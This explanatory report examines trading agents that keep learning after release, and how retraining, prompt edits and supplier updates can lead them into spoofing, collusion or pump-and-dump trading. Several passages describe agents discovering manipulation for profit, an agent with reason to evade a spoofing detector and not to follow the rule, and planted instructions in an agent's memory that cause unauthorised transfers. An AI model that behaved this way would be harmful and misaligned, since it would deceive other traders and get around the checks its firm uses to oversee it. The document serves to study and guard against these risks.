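# Trading agents that keep learning after release: change control, re-testing and live monitoring against market manipulation

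## Trading agents, market manipulation and the rule to test before release

Algorithmic trading is the buying and selling of securities by computer programs that place orders without a person approving each one. European and British rules require investment firms to test these programs before they trade and again after any substantial change. Lawmakers had in mind programs that change only when programmers alter them. Much trading software now contains models that learn from data, and some of it can keep learning after release. Software that keeps learning can pass its tests and, within months, trade in ways that nobody has tested, including ways that amount to market manipulation.

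### The order book and the agent

Shares on most exchanges trade through an order book, a list of outstanding orders to buy and sell, each with a price and a number of shares. The best bid is the highest price any buyer in the book will pay, the best ask is the lowest price any seller will accept, and the spread is the gap between them. An order trades at once if it matches one on the other side. Otherwise it waits until someone trades against it or its owner cancels it. Traders constantly cancel orders for honest reasons, because prices move and an out-of-date quote loses money. Market makers, the firms that keep both a bid and an ask in the book to try to earn the spread, cancel more than most.

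A trading agent is software that decides for itself whether and when to place or cancel orders, and at what price and size. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, borrow a definition from computer science in which an autonomous agent senses its environment and acts on it "so as to effect what it senses in the future". This definition suits a market because other traders react to an agent's order when it appears in the book, and the agent then observes their reaction.

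An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. A programmer can write one by hand, for instance "if the price has risen more than 1% in ten seconds, buy". In a learned model, training sets the policy by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how much each input counts. *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, an account by the Dutch financial markets regulator (AFM) of its 2022 investigation, gives a simple example. A model that predicts whether the next trade will be a purchase or a sale might attach a large positive weight to the number of shares waiting on the buy side. The longer that queue, the more strongly the model predicts a rise. Changing the weight can change the order the agent places in response to the same order book.

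Trading systems differ in how much of the decision they leave to the learned model. In many, the model only forecasts a price, and hand-written code decides what to do with the forecast. In others, the model picks the action itself, usually after reinforcement learning, which is trial-and-error training that strengthens whichever actions have earned the most. AFM gives the example of a market maker whose model places a buy order at the fifth-best price in the book because orders there contributed most to profitable runs in the past. The programmer supplied the list of possible price levels but did not know in advance which one the model would choose.

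### An agent that changes every night

Suppose a firm uses an agent to make a market in one stock. The agent observes the order book, the recent price and its own holding of shares. It sets the price and size of a bid and an ask, and decides when to cancel them. After each day's close, the firm retrains the agent on its orders from the last 60 trading days and their outcomes. The next morning, a version with new weights starts quoting.

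The firm ran its full set of tests only once, on the first version it released (the tested baseline). It releases a new version every trading day, or about 250 a year. Each night one day of orders drops out of the training data and another comes in, so each version usually differs little from the one before, but the changes add up. After 60 nights, none of the baseline's training data is left, and the agent learns only from orders that the baseline and its successors placed in the live market.

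Scheduled retraining of this sort is the most orderly way for an agent to change. Each version has a release date and its weights stay fixed through the trading day, so a firm could in principle test each version before the market opens. Such retraining is also common practice, at least among the high-frequency firms that AFM studied, which regularly updated their models' weights. The regulator noted that these updates could change how the algorithms behaved.

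An agent that learns online updates its weights while it trades, without pausing, so testers never have a finished version to examine. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body of banks, investors and other market participants that writes conduct standards, explores the risks through a hypothetical example in *AI in Trading* (2026). Two corporate bond dealers each deploy an agent that learns continuously from its own executions and adjusts its spreads, order sizes and quotes with little human input.

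An agent's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. This in-context adaptation matters most where the agent contains a language model, because the model's behaviour depends on the instructions, stored notes and documents it is given. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) describes academic work on cryptocurrency trading agents that keep old logs and messages as long-term memory. An attacker could plant instructions in that material to make an agent carry out unauthorised transfers, and the planted text continued to affect the agent's behaviour afterwards. Comparing the model's weights before and after the attack would have shown no difference.

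Finally, the change may come from outside the firm. A trading firm may rent a model, or buy a score that a supplier computes from news reports, and the supplier may update either one on its own timetable. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, published their fourth joint survey of the industry, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. Third parties provide 53% of the AI systems that firms rate as most material (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). A Chinese news report that relays the Financial Times, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), adds that only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. These figures cover every use of AI in finance, from customer service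 to fraud detection, so they show how much firms depend on suppliers in general but not how many trading agents a supplier could alter.

Behavioural drift is a gradual change in what an agent does in the market, whatever the cause. The AFM points out that a self-learning algorithm's actions may drift because of new data, changing market conditions or feedback from the market itself, even when its code stays the same. A firm that logs only code changes would have no record of this drift.

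### Manipulation and spoofing

Market manipulation is conduct that gives other traders a false picture of supply, demand or price, or that holds a price at an artificial level. Spoofing, the form that matters most for an agent that quotes prices, means misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel.

Suppose the best bid for a stock is €10.00 and the best ask is €10.04, with 500 shares on each side. A trader wants to sell 500 shares for more than €10.00 each, so she offers them at €10.03. At the same time, she places buy orders for 10,000 shares at €9.99 that she doesn't want filled. Other firms' algorithms register 10,500 shares of demand against 1,000 on offer and raise their price forecasts. One of them buys her shares at €10.03 because of demand that never existed, and she cancels the buy orders. She has made only €15 more than she would have by selling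 at the bid, but a computer can repeat the process all day.

This tactic works because so many algorithms read the order book in the same way. AFM lists the imbalance between buy and sell orders among the usual inputs of the models it examined, and warns that relying heavily on the order book may make such models easier to manipulate. An agent that learns from its own results could learn to exploit this weakness without any notion of deceiving anyone. It would need only a record in which large orders, soon cancelled, came before better prices. Agents in simulated markets have already learned this kind of manipulation.

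In the European Union, article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation governs market manipulation. It covers any transaction, order or other behaviour that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about the supply of, demand for or price of a financial instrument, or that secures the price at an abnormal or artificial level. It expressly includes orders and cancellations by algorithmic strategies that have these effects. A trader can argue in defence that the reasons were legitimate and the conduct followed an accepted market practice, but the regulator does not have to prove that anyone meant to mislead. The UK has its own version of the regulation.

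US law depends more on state of mind. The anti-spoofing clause of the Commodity Exchange Act, which governs futures and other derivatives, defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". For a single stock, US authorities use the general provisions against fraud and manipulation in securities law, and usually have to show intent or something close to it. This requirement is hard to apply when a model arrived at the pattern by itself. The firm's staff may never have wanted the orders cancelled, and it is far from clear what it would mean for a model to intend anything. Azzutti and colleagues argue that AI trading can manipulate a market regardless of human intent, and that existing legal safeguards are inadequate for it.

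### Design duties, and what a test certifies

Liability for harm applies after the event, when a regulator finds a suspicious pattern, establishes that it broke the law and imposes a penalty. A design duty governs how a firm builds and maintains a system, and it applies whether or not harm follows. A firm that skips a required test has broken its duty even if every order its algorithm sent was legitimate. Besides testing, the usual design duties in algorithmic trading include limits on the size and price of orders, and a kill function, which cancels all of an algorithm's open orders at once and stops it trading. Such duties matter more where intent is hard to prove, because a regulator can enforce them without proving it.

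The duty to test before release has a weakness when the system keeps changing, because a test certifies only one version. In the example, the model trading the stock on the 61st morning after release is the sixtieth retrained version. The original certificate applies to that model only to the extent that the baseline's good conduct has survived retraining. AFM warns that later training can weaken protections that a firm built in earlier, and the regulator wants firms to be able to show that their safeguards against abuse still work after deployment and retraining.

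Many practitioners would put more emphasis on what an algorithm does than on how it reaches its decisions. The firms in the 2022 investigation tended to tell AFM that an algorithm should be judged by its orders and trades, and that monitoring its conduct was therefore enough. FMSB similarly expects attempts to explain complex models to run into practical limits, and prefers independent controls between the model and the market, such as price collars and caps on order size and position. This approach has some merit, since other traders see only the orders. But price collars and size caps check orders one at a time, and each order in a spoof can pass, so detecting the spoof requires looking at the sequence. For the bond-dealing agents it imagines, FMSB therefore asks for further controls that can recognise prohibited patterns. It also concedes that, under present rules, it would be difficult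 to establish how a firm should test agents with that much autonomy.

### How common such agents are

FMSB says that agents like the one in the example are not yet in use. Its members say AI is mostly used in small modules of larger trading systems, where it estimates liquidity, recommends a venue or helps to predict a price. They say human traders supervise the whole system and no market-facing AI runs with full autonomy. This account is based on discussions with practitioners, not a count, and FMSB is an industry body that also concludes that there is no clear need for separate AI rules. The survey results mostly support its account of autonomy but are less reassuring about learning.

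AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026) reports answers from 323 firms in the first half of 2025. Of the 36 proprietary traders, which trade with their own money, 26 used AI or planned to within a year. Of those 26, 65% used it to optimise the parameters of trading algorithms and 62% to improve trading strategies. Across all licence types, thirteen firms used reinforcement learning. In 2022 the regulator found no reinforcement learning in the trading algorithms of the high-frequency firms it sampled, though some of them expected to use it before long. The two samples differ, and the thirteen firms may use the technique for something other than trading, so the figures do not establish a trend, but they make it unsafe to assume that trading algorithms still do not use it.

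The British figures are more recent. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put adoption at 75%, and Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026) put it at 86%. According to 凤凰网, 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents of some kind, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades. About 100 firms completed the survey, and all the answers were self-reported.

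These answers need careful reading because respondents mean different things by "AI" and "agent". In its interviews, AFM found that a firm might deny using machine learning in its trading, then say yes when asked whether its algorithms used a price or volatility estimate from a learned model. When the regulator asked this narrower question, it found a machine-learning component in 80% to 100% of the sampled firms' algorithms for shares and futures. A bank can truthfully say that no AI decides its trades even when forecasts from learned models, updated at intervals, guide thousands of its orders.

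How often firms update their models is harder to establish. The 2022 investigation found only that they did so regularly. AFM's 2026 study cites it as evidence of a shift to systems that "learn in real-time", which goes further than the original finding. FMSB mentions models that update in real time as though risk managers already know how to handle them, but doesn't say how many there are. Among investors, InvestmentNews' *AI is gaining traction with buy-side equity traders* reports that an analyst at the research firm Coalition Greenwich called real-time optimisation of trading algorithms "the holy grail" and a risky proposition, which sounds more like an ambition than a common practice. The agent in the example is therefore ordinary in having its weights updated on a schedule, but unusual in choosing which orders to place and cancel. On this evidence, far fewer firms give a model that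 freedom, which an agent would need in order to learn to spoof.

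## How retraining on live results can teach an agent to manipulate

If an agent chooses its own orders and retraining favours the orders that made money, a market where spoofing is profitable will push the agent towards spoofing. It is hard to say whether a real agent that has passed its tests would learn to spoof as the simulated ones did, because most of the experiments start with an untrained agent.

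### The loop from order to profit to policy

Suppose an agent makes a market in one stock and is retrained every night. During the day, other firms' algorithms react to its orders, and their reactions affect the prices at which it buys and sells. Its own firm records each order and the profit or loss that followed. Retraining then adjusts the agent's weights so that it is more likely to repeat orders that came before good results. The next day, the agent places more orders of that kind, so the next night's data contain more of them.

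An agent can start learning to manipulate by accident. Suppose it holds more shares than its target and is offering some at the best ask. For ordinary reasons, it also has a large bid a little below the market. The bid draws in a buyer for the agent's shares, just as a deliberate spoof would, and the agent cancels it once the price has moved. The record shows a large bid, a quick sale at a good price and a cancellation, but not why the sale went well, so retraining treats the sequence like any other profitable one.

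The bid earned nothing, since the money came from the sale a moment later, but learning methods have a standard way of crediting the earlier step. In Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, the agent keeps a value, written Q(s, a), for taking action a in situation s. This value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. The large bid makes the order book lean towards buyers, which is a good situation for an agent with shares to sell. Placing the bid therefore acquires a high value, even though no one trades against it.

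### Why a replay of past prices misses it

Traders usually evaluate a new strategy with a backtest, which replays recorded prices and calculates what the strategy would have earned. The traders in the recording have already made their decisions, so if the agent adds a bid for 10,000 shares, none of them raises a forecast or buys sooner. The spoofing pattern then earns about what the sale would have earned without the bid, minus losses from the times when a falling price would have left the agent owning 10,000 unwanted shares. A backtest will therefore tend to score spoofing slightly below honest quoting, which would be correct if traders in the live market didn't react either.

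The following illustration uses invented numbers. After testing, the agent values honest quoting at 1.0 per attempt and the spoofing pattern at 0.9. In the live market honest quoting still earns 1.0, but the spoofing pattern earns 1.3, because other traders now respond to it. After each attempt the agent updates its value by the rule

Q ← Q + 0.05(r − Q)

where r is the reward it has just received. The rule moves the old value 5% of the way towards the latest reward, so the first live attempt at spoofing takes it from 0.9 to 0.92. The gap to 1.3 starts at 0.4 and shrinks by 5% each time. After n attempts the value is therefore

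Q = 1.3 − 0.4(0.95)^n

The value of spoofing is 0.990 after five attempts and 1.006 after six. From then on, an agent that picks the action with the higher value will choose to spoof. A smaller live advantage only delays the switch. If spoofing earned 1.05 instead of 1.3, its value would pass 1.0 on the 22nd attempt.

The arithmetic leaves out two obstacles. First, an agent that always takes the action it values most would never try the spoofing pattern while it values it at 0.9, so it would never learn that the pattern earns 1.3. It needs either accidents like the one above or deliberate random exploration, which reinforcement learning normally includes. If it tries the pattern once in every thousand decisions, six attempts take about 6,000 decisions, which a fast market maker can make in a day.

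The other obstacle is noise, because live profits vary widely from one attempt to the next. If the standard deviation of a single reward is 5, the agent needs roughly 1,100 attempts before a difference of 0.3 equals twice the standard error and can be distinguished from chance. Under the 5% rule, a single reward that differs from the current value by one standard deviation moves that value by 0.25, so the agent may start spoofing, stop and start again.

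Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, compared a replay with a market that reacts. The simulated market held 900 traders, who based their expectations on the stock's fundamental value, its recent trend and random noise. The learner could buy one share, sell one share or do nothing at each of 800 moments. A genetic algorithm searched for the best list of 800 actions by keeping the most profitable lists, splicing them together and altering some entries at random. It tested 10,000 lists in each of 1,500 generations, which took 15 million runs of the market.

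When the learner's trades moved prices, the winning list bought heavily early on, waited while trend-followers pushed the price up, and then sold. When prices stayed fixed, as in a backtest, the winning list mostly bought because the stock was below its fundamental value, which is ordinary investing. The algorithm scored lists on profit alone, so it discovered the manipulation on its own. The strategy resembles a pump-and-dump scheme more than spoofing, since every order was a real trade.

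Mizuta ran the experiment only once, and the winning list is a memorised series of trades that fits one market and can't be tested on another. The simulated traders were also easy to exploit because the weight they put on the trend could be as high as 100, against a maximum of 1 for fundamental value. The experiment achieved its aim of showing that such a discovery can happen, but it provides little evidence of how often it would.

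Mizuta concluded that there is no need to worry about an AI trader discovering manipulation as long as it learns from backtests. Nightly retraining on an agent's own live trading does not give the same protection. Although the agent learns offline from a fixed record after the market has closed, the prices in that record include other traders' reactions to its orders.

### Agents that found manipulation for themselves

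*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) reports the clearest experiment on spoofing. The simulated exchange had 1,000 traders who traded on private estimates of the stock's value and ten high-frequency traders who predicted prices from the imbalance in the order book. Byrd first wrote a spoofing strategy by hand and confirmed that it made money there, then replaced it with a Q-learning agent. The agent's reward was the profit or loss on each position it closed, less a small fee for every message to the exchange. It could buy at the market price, bid slightly below it, sell, cancel, refresh a bid or do nothing. It trained for ten simulated days, and the results come from ten more.

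Byrd trained a neural network to score sequences of 20 orders and cancellations for spoofing, from 0 to 1. A hand-written honest strategy scored 0.000, a hand-written spoofing policy scored 0.842, and the learning agent averaged 0.755. At its most profitable order size, the agent made about $121,000 a day, while a restricted version that could only buy at the market price, sell or do nothing made $405. The restricted version had no waiting orders to cancel, and its score was effectively zero.

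The agent discovered spoofing, but in a market where Byrd had already checked that spoofing was possible and profitable. The profits shouldn't be taken literally, because the traders who followed the order book kept following it despite losing an average of about $547,000 at the order size that worked best for the agent. A real firm losing that much would change its model or switch it off. The score is also limited, because the network learned to recognize spoofing from variations on a single hand-written strategy.

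Byrd then used the same network to restrain the agent. One method cut the reward for a profitable trade in proportion to the spoofing score, and the other made the agent less likely to choose actions that would raise it. The average score fell to 0.072 with the first method and 0.043 with the second. Daily profits fell to about $20,000 and $22,000, roughly a third of what the unrestrained agent earned in the same comparison. The restraint works, but a firm that uses it earns less for as long as spoofing would be profitable.

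In Byrd's simulation, the agent deceived traders that were programs written for the purpose. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023) start from real order books instead. They measured how fast orders filled on Nasdaq in April 2023 at different balances of buy and sell volume. An order to sell Apple shares at the best ask had a 12.9% chance of filling within one second when the book was balanced, and a 19.1% chance when the volume at the best bid was more than twice that at the best ask. For Cisco, the chance rose from 1.5% to 3.8%.

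Cartea and colleagues put these probabilities into a model of a market maker whose algorithm maximises profit minus a penalty for holding inventory. The algorithm can place a small or large order to buy or sell, trade at the market price, or wait. A large bid followed by an offer to sell is a spoof, even though none of the individual actions is. The researchers derive conditions under which such sequences are the best strategy, and every stock they examined met these conditions for some range of the inventory penalty. The result doesn't depend on the learning method, because it concerns the strategy that any successful learner would approach.

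They found that spoofing becomes optimal more often as the market maker tolerates more inventory and as the spread widens. An agent that the firm retrains could therefore have an honest best strategy in a calm month and a manipulative one after spreads widen, or after someone relaxes a risk setting to improve returns, even if the learning code stays the same.

The weak point is the inference from observed order books to spoofed ones. When a book tilts towards buyers without spoofing, real buyers are often present, and they, rather than the book's appearance, may account for some of the extra sales. A false bid might therefore raise the chance of a sale by less than the Nasdaq figures suggest. Cartea and colleagues do relax their assumption that a large order always tilts the book, and the conditions still hold if the order meaningfully raises the probability of a tilt.

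An agent may also find ways to manipulate prices with real trades. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a market in which each trade moves the price permanently, but large trades move it only a little more than small ones. In their main setting, doubling the size of a trade increases its permanent effect by about 7%. A trader can therefore buy in 20 small steps, raising the price each time, and then sell everything at once, which lowers the price only a little more than one purchase raised it. The agent was not told this rule. It saw only the time, its holdings and the price, and had to finish with no shares. After 500 practice rounds, it had settled on buying for 20 steps and then selling everything in the last step. It discovered the scheme itself, but the way the reward was written made it buy first rather than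 sell first.

The agent's profit depended on volatility. When Tsaknaki and colleagues set volatility at a realistic level, based on Microsoft's share price in April 2018, the agent's profit over 1,000 test runs was indistinguishable from zero, as was that of a strategy calculated with full knowledge of the market. The learned strategy made a statistically significant profit only when volatility was about a sixth or an eighth of the realistic level. Time is also a constraint. The volatility figure assumes large orders that take 0.39 of a day on average, so 500 rounds would take 195 trading days. An agent that spoofs gets feedback within seconds, which is one reason to expect it to learn spoofing sooner.

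### Studies that build the manipulation in

Some studies of manipulative agents don't show whether an agent would discover manipulation by itself, because the designers supplied it. In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) gave their trader separate actions for honest and manipulative buying and selling, and assumed that manipulation could overcome a shortage of willing counterparties. A program then calculated the best action in each of eight situations, without trial and error in a market. When both kinds of action cost the same, spoofing was among the best choices in most situations, and from one of them it reached the trader's target in two steps instead of four.

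They also simulated returns on two US share indexes over periods of 92 days. Spoofing returned 7.68% on average, honest trading 6.85%, and buying and holding 5.83%. The standard deviation was about 6 percentage points for both spoofing and honest trading, so spoofing's advantage of 0.83 points is small by comparison.

More usefully, they found that raising the cost of a manipulative action from 1 to 4.53, to represent a fine, removed spoofing from the best strategy. Spoofing remained even when manipulation had only a 10% chance of working. A learning agent, however, can respond only to costs that appear in its reward. A regulator's fine arrives years after the orders that caused it, so an agent that learns from its last 60 trading days will never connect the two. For the prospect of a fine to influence the agent, the firm has to build a penalty into its training, as Byrd did.

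*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) trains three types of agent on hourly cryptocurrency prices and calls one of them the "manipulator". This agent trades a lot because its designers gave it a bonus for turnover. The agents can't place or cancel orders in a book, and their trades don't affect prices, so they can't carry out spoofing or pump-and-dump schemes. The manipulators had the fewest spells of heavy losses, but theirs lasted the longest. This result comes from a pilot with one training run per configuration, and it shows how the strategy fared on recorded prices, not how it would affect a market. The study supports the accepted view that rewards shape conduct, but it provides no evidence on whether an honest reward can lead to manipulation.

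### When several agents learn together

So far, this section has considered one learner among traders who follow fixed rules. Real markets may contain several learners, which can arrive at joint conduct that none would find alone. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated speculators with private information, each controlled by its own learning algorithm. According to *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech by an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, these speculators sometimes earned almost as much as a full cartel would. They had no instruction to collude and no reward for it, so they too discovered the behaviour themselves.

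The agents reached this outcome in two ways. In markets with little noise, each agent traded cautiously, which kept profits high for all of them. If the price moved as though one agent had traded aggressively, the others began trading aggressively too, and the threat of this response made deviating unprofitable. Goldstein (2026), in a presentation for the European Central Bank's annual forum, calls this "artificial intelligence" and the second way "artificial stupidity". The second way occurs in noisy markets, where aggressive trading sometimes loses money through bad luck. An agent that lowers its estimate of aggressive trading after a few losses stops trying it and never learns that it is usually profitable. When all the agents make this mistake, they all trade too cautiously, and the effect is much the same as if they had agreed to do so. In both cases the market became less liquid and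 prices carried less information.

Collusion of this kind isn't spoofing, and each agent's orders may look innocent on their own. Later work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji describes behaviour closer to manipulation. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* models agents that anticipate how today's trades will affect tomorrow's market. The model contains a few informed speculators, trend-following investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs too constrained to fully correct the price. According to Goldstein, the speculators learn to buy aggressively at the same time, which creates a bubble, and then to unwind together, which produces something like a crash. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes this as manipulating the trend-following investors. The agents learned the strategy, but the modellers,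 as in Mizuta's market, had included the investors it exploits.

Whether an agent learns to manipulate seems to depend more on the presence of trend-followers than on the agent's skill. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, proves a related result for exchanges where a formula sets the price. A trader there can't profit from moving the price alone, because the effect of its purchase cancels out when it sells. If a herd of trend-followers is present, however, trading with the herd can be profitable and trading against it always loses money, so agents that learn from profit join in. Runs of falling prices can then last 6.3 periods on average, compared with 1.2 in an equally volatile market where traders trade against each price move. Whether a learner destabilises a market may therefore depend on who else is trading there, and a test in a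 simulated market can be too lenient if it leaves out the traders who are easiest to exploit.

### Forgetting and opponent shaping

Retraining can change an agent's tested conduct for reasons other than profit from manipulation. Hall raises two possibilities, neither of which requires the agent to first discover a profitable spoof by chance.

Retraining can erase an agent's restraint through what machine-learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites something the model learned earlier. A neural network doesn't store each rule separately, so the weights that keep the agent from placing large orders and cancelling them also help set its prices and sizes. Suppose the firm trained the baseline on simulated opportunities to profit from spoofing and penalised it whenever it spoofed, but nightly retraining uses only live orders from the last 60 days. If those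 orders include few such opportunities and the nightly objective has no penalty for spoofing, retraining can weaken the restraint as it adjusts the weights to fit recent prices. This can happen even if spoofing has never earned the agent anything. If the agent then tries spoofing and profits, later retraining can reinforce it.

Hall says managers must keep reinforcing the rules, for example by mixing the original lessons into each round of training, and must keep testing whether the agents still follow them. Byrd's restrained agents don't show how urgent this is, because they learned with the detector in place and Byrd did not then remove it and retrain them to see whether their good conduct lasted.

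The other possibility is opponent shaping, in which one learning agent influences what another learns. A trading agent learns largely from other traders' responses, so a rival that changes its responses changes what the agent learns. For example, a competitor's algorithm might learn to follow our market maker's large bids by buying ahead of them. It does this for its own profit, but each time it buys from the market maker, it rewards the market maker for having placed a large bid. The two can settle into a routine that neither firm designed and that neither agent would have learned from the other's earlier version. Some researchers deliberately build agents that shape their opponents by accounting for how their own moves will alter an opponent's next update.

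Cartea and colleagues modelled two market makers run by learning algorithms. When both algorithms trained offline, whether they coordinated or interfered with each other depended on their starting inventories. When both learned online, they reliably learned to coordinate, and either one benefited from the other's spoofing or each benefited from the other's. If this carries over to real markets, continuous learning adds a risk beyond that of a poor starting policy. A firm that tests its agent against competitors as they behaved last month would miss this risk.

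Hall adds that a firm training an agent to comply has to check that the agent has learned to value the rule itself, and not merely to avoid getting caught. Byrd's method raises this concern because an agent that loses reward whenever a detector fires has as much reason to find manipulation the detector doesn't recognise as to stop manipulating. Byrd acknowledges that the guidance can inhibit only what the detector recognises.

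### From learning to drift

These studies establish that pursuing profit can lead a learning agent to manipulate, but none of them takes an agent that has passed its tests, retrains it on its own live results and tests it again. The agents of Byrd and of Tsaknaki and colleagues began with almost no policy, and Mizuta's search began with random lists. The studies don't establish whether a competent, honest agent would learn to manipulate, or how long that would take.

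An agent might learn to manipulate faster in live trading than in simulation. A trained market maker can already sell at a good price, so it needs to learn only one extra step, and it places enough orders to learn from small differences. But in an ordinary firm, the factors that slow learning may well outweigh these. Random exploration costs money, so a firm will allow little of it in live trading. Sixty days of training data, made up mostly of honest orders, changes slowly. Caps on order size limit how far the agent can skew the order book, and surveillance staff may notice the first few attempts. Other firms, unlike simulated traders, stop reacting to signals that lose them money.

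Researchers could use existing tools to estimate how quickly retraining might lead an agent to spoof. They could train an agent on recorded prices until it passed a spoofing test, then release it into a simulated market that reacts to its trades. Each night they would retrain it on its own last 60 days of results and score the new version on the same test. Repeating this a few hundred times, with different amounts of exploration and noise, would give a distribution of the number of nights until the score crosses a threshold. A second group of agents, whose nightly training kept the original penalty for spoofing, would show how much of the drift is due to forgetting.

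None of these works documents a live case either. Hall said in 2024 that the risks lay in possible future uses of such agents and that he was not seeing them in the market. That is only mildly reassuring, because FMSB members say agents with this much freedom are not yet in use. A case could also be hard to recognise from outside the firm, because a spoof an agent learned leaves the same orders and cancellations in the exchange's data as one a programmer wrote. Telling them apart would require the firm's own training records.

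## How an agent's behaviour changes when its weights do not

A firm could stop retraining its agent and still find, months later, that the agent trades differently. The firm could compare checksums, short codes computed from each file's contents, to see whether the live model's weights match the tested ones. They would match exactly, so the check would not explain the change. If the firm rents the model, it has no file to check.

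An agent whose weights stay fixed may still behave differently because the market changes, someone edits its instructions or data, a supplier makes an update, or the agent keeps notes about its own trading. Most of the recent experiments use language models. Few trading firms let such models choose orders, but Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) point out in *TradeGauntlet* that some brokers now let customers' agents place and cancel them.

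### Market conditions missing from the tests

A fixed policy produces some action in every situation, including those nobody tested. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tests three language models on 108 market snapshots, showing each model every snapshot three times. When a snapshot contained no news headline, GPT-5.6 Luna never traded. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89% of cases where the price had fallen by 6% and its position was losing money. A firm that tested the DeepSeek model only in calm markets would first see this selling in a crash.

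The same rule can also look competitive in one market and collusive in another. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, simulated a market in which two traders privately know what an asset is worth, while random orders from others partly hide their trades. A cartel would trade less than two competitors, so as to move the price less and share a larger profit. Tran and Yu's index is 0 when total trading is at the competitive level and 1 when it is at the cartel's. If each trader always orders b shares per unit of value, the index is

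4(1 − 1.41b/s)

where s is the market's depth, measured by the volume of random orders. With b = 1, the index is −1.66 at a depth of 1, zero at 1.41 and 1.17 at 2. Neither trader reacts to the other, yet in the deepest of these markets they seem to hold back more than a cartel would. A small language model that Tran and Yu trained settled on this rule and scored 1.18 at a depth of 2.

A firm can check whether new market conditions caused a change in behaviour by running the tested version of the agent on recent market data. If that version places the same orders as the live agent, the policy has not changed and the original tests were too narrow.

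### Other traders who react differently

An agent can also place the same orders as before and have a different effect because other firms have changed their algorithms. Nandi and colleagues ran fixed trading scripts in a simulated order book, once with background quotes that shifted towards the heavier side of the book and once with quotes that did not. One script was a patient market maker with an honest purpose. When quotes reacted to orders near the best price, with a strength fitted to Microsoft's shares, this script ended 20.0 tick-lots better off than when they did not react (a tick-lot is the smallest price step on one lot of shares). It gained more from the reaction than any of the spoofing-like schedules that the researchers' search program had found.

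The strength of the reaction varies widely between real stocks. Nandi and colleagues studied five Nasdaq stocks on one day in 2012 and estimated how far the price tended to move in the next second as the top of the book went from balanced to containing only buyers. The estimate was 0.479 of a half-spread for Microsoft, 0.348 for Intel and 0.018 for Apple. Microsoft and Intel usually had the narrowest possible spread, while Apple's was several price steps wide. These estimates are predictions from past prices and don't prove that the orders caused the moves. But they suggest that a share split, or a new competitor that reads the book, could make a harmless large bid much more influential. This could matter legally because the test in European law is whether an order is likely to mislead, which depends partly on who is reading it.

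A new counterpart can change the outcome even more directly. Tran and Yu trained a small model to set prices against a rival that kept undercutting it, and the model learned to match the cuts. When it then faced a copy of itself, there were no cuts to match. In one run, the pair kept prices around the monopoly level and earned 96% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn compared with competing firms.

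Tran and Yu detect such reactions by copying a running simulation, forcing one agent to deviate for a single period, and comparing its rival's behaviour with that in the undisturbed copy. A firm can't copy the live market, but it can track how prices move after its own orders. If the agent's orders look the same but prices move more in response, other traders are the likely cause.

### Edits to prompts, tools and data feeds

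Changing one sentence in a prompt can change how a language-model agent trades. Nandi and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a market maker in 12-minute sessions with a decision every minute. With no controls on its orders, it traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. After they added a one-sentence reminder about conduct, it did so in 2 of 30. An engineer who deleted that sentence to shorten the prompt could undo the improvement without changing the model's weights. The same reminder gave the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 no detectable benefit and reduced its trading. In *ReguSim* (2026), removing the text of the trading rules from a DeepSeek model's prompt raised the share of its orders that were attempted violations from 10.0% to 21.7%.

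Edits that look harmless can make an agent less safe. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a program search for the sequence of steps that best solved ordinary coding tasks. The selected sequence made three attempts and combined them. Using it, the agent refused 5.6% of requests for harmful code, down from 36.3%, partly because the combining step favoured detailed answers. A new tool can also let an agent act in ways its tests did not cover. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) considers agents that learn to move prices by publishing text, which a test of order-book conduct would miss.

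A change in an agent's data feed can change its behaviour even when its weights stay the same. When *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* added one unsourced headline about a regulatory investigation to its snapshots, Luna sold in 77% of cases, and the DeepSeek and Gemini models sold in every case. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) argues that many agents reading the same false item could together produce orders that resemble manipulation, such as layering (stacking orders at several prices to distort the order book). Its experiments do not cover layering, because the test agent placed only orders that execute immediately.

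None of these edits changes the firm's model file. To measure an edit's effect, the firm can run the same market snapshots through the old and new configurations, provided it has kept the old one. It should run each snapshot many times through both, because a language model's answers vary.

### A supplier's update

With a rented model, even the weights may change without the firm's knowledge. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a supplier can serve a different or compressed model under the advertised name. Customers receive only the model's answers, so they cannot check its weights.

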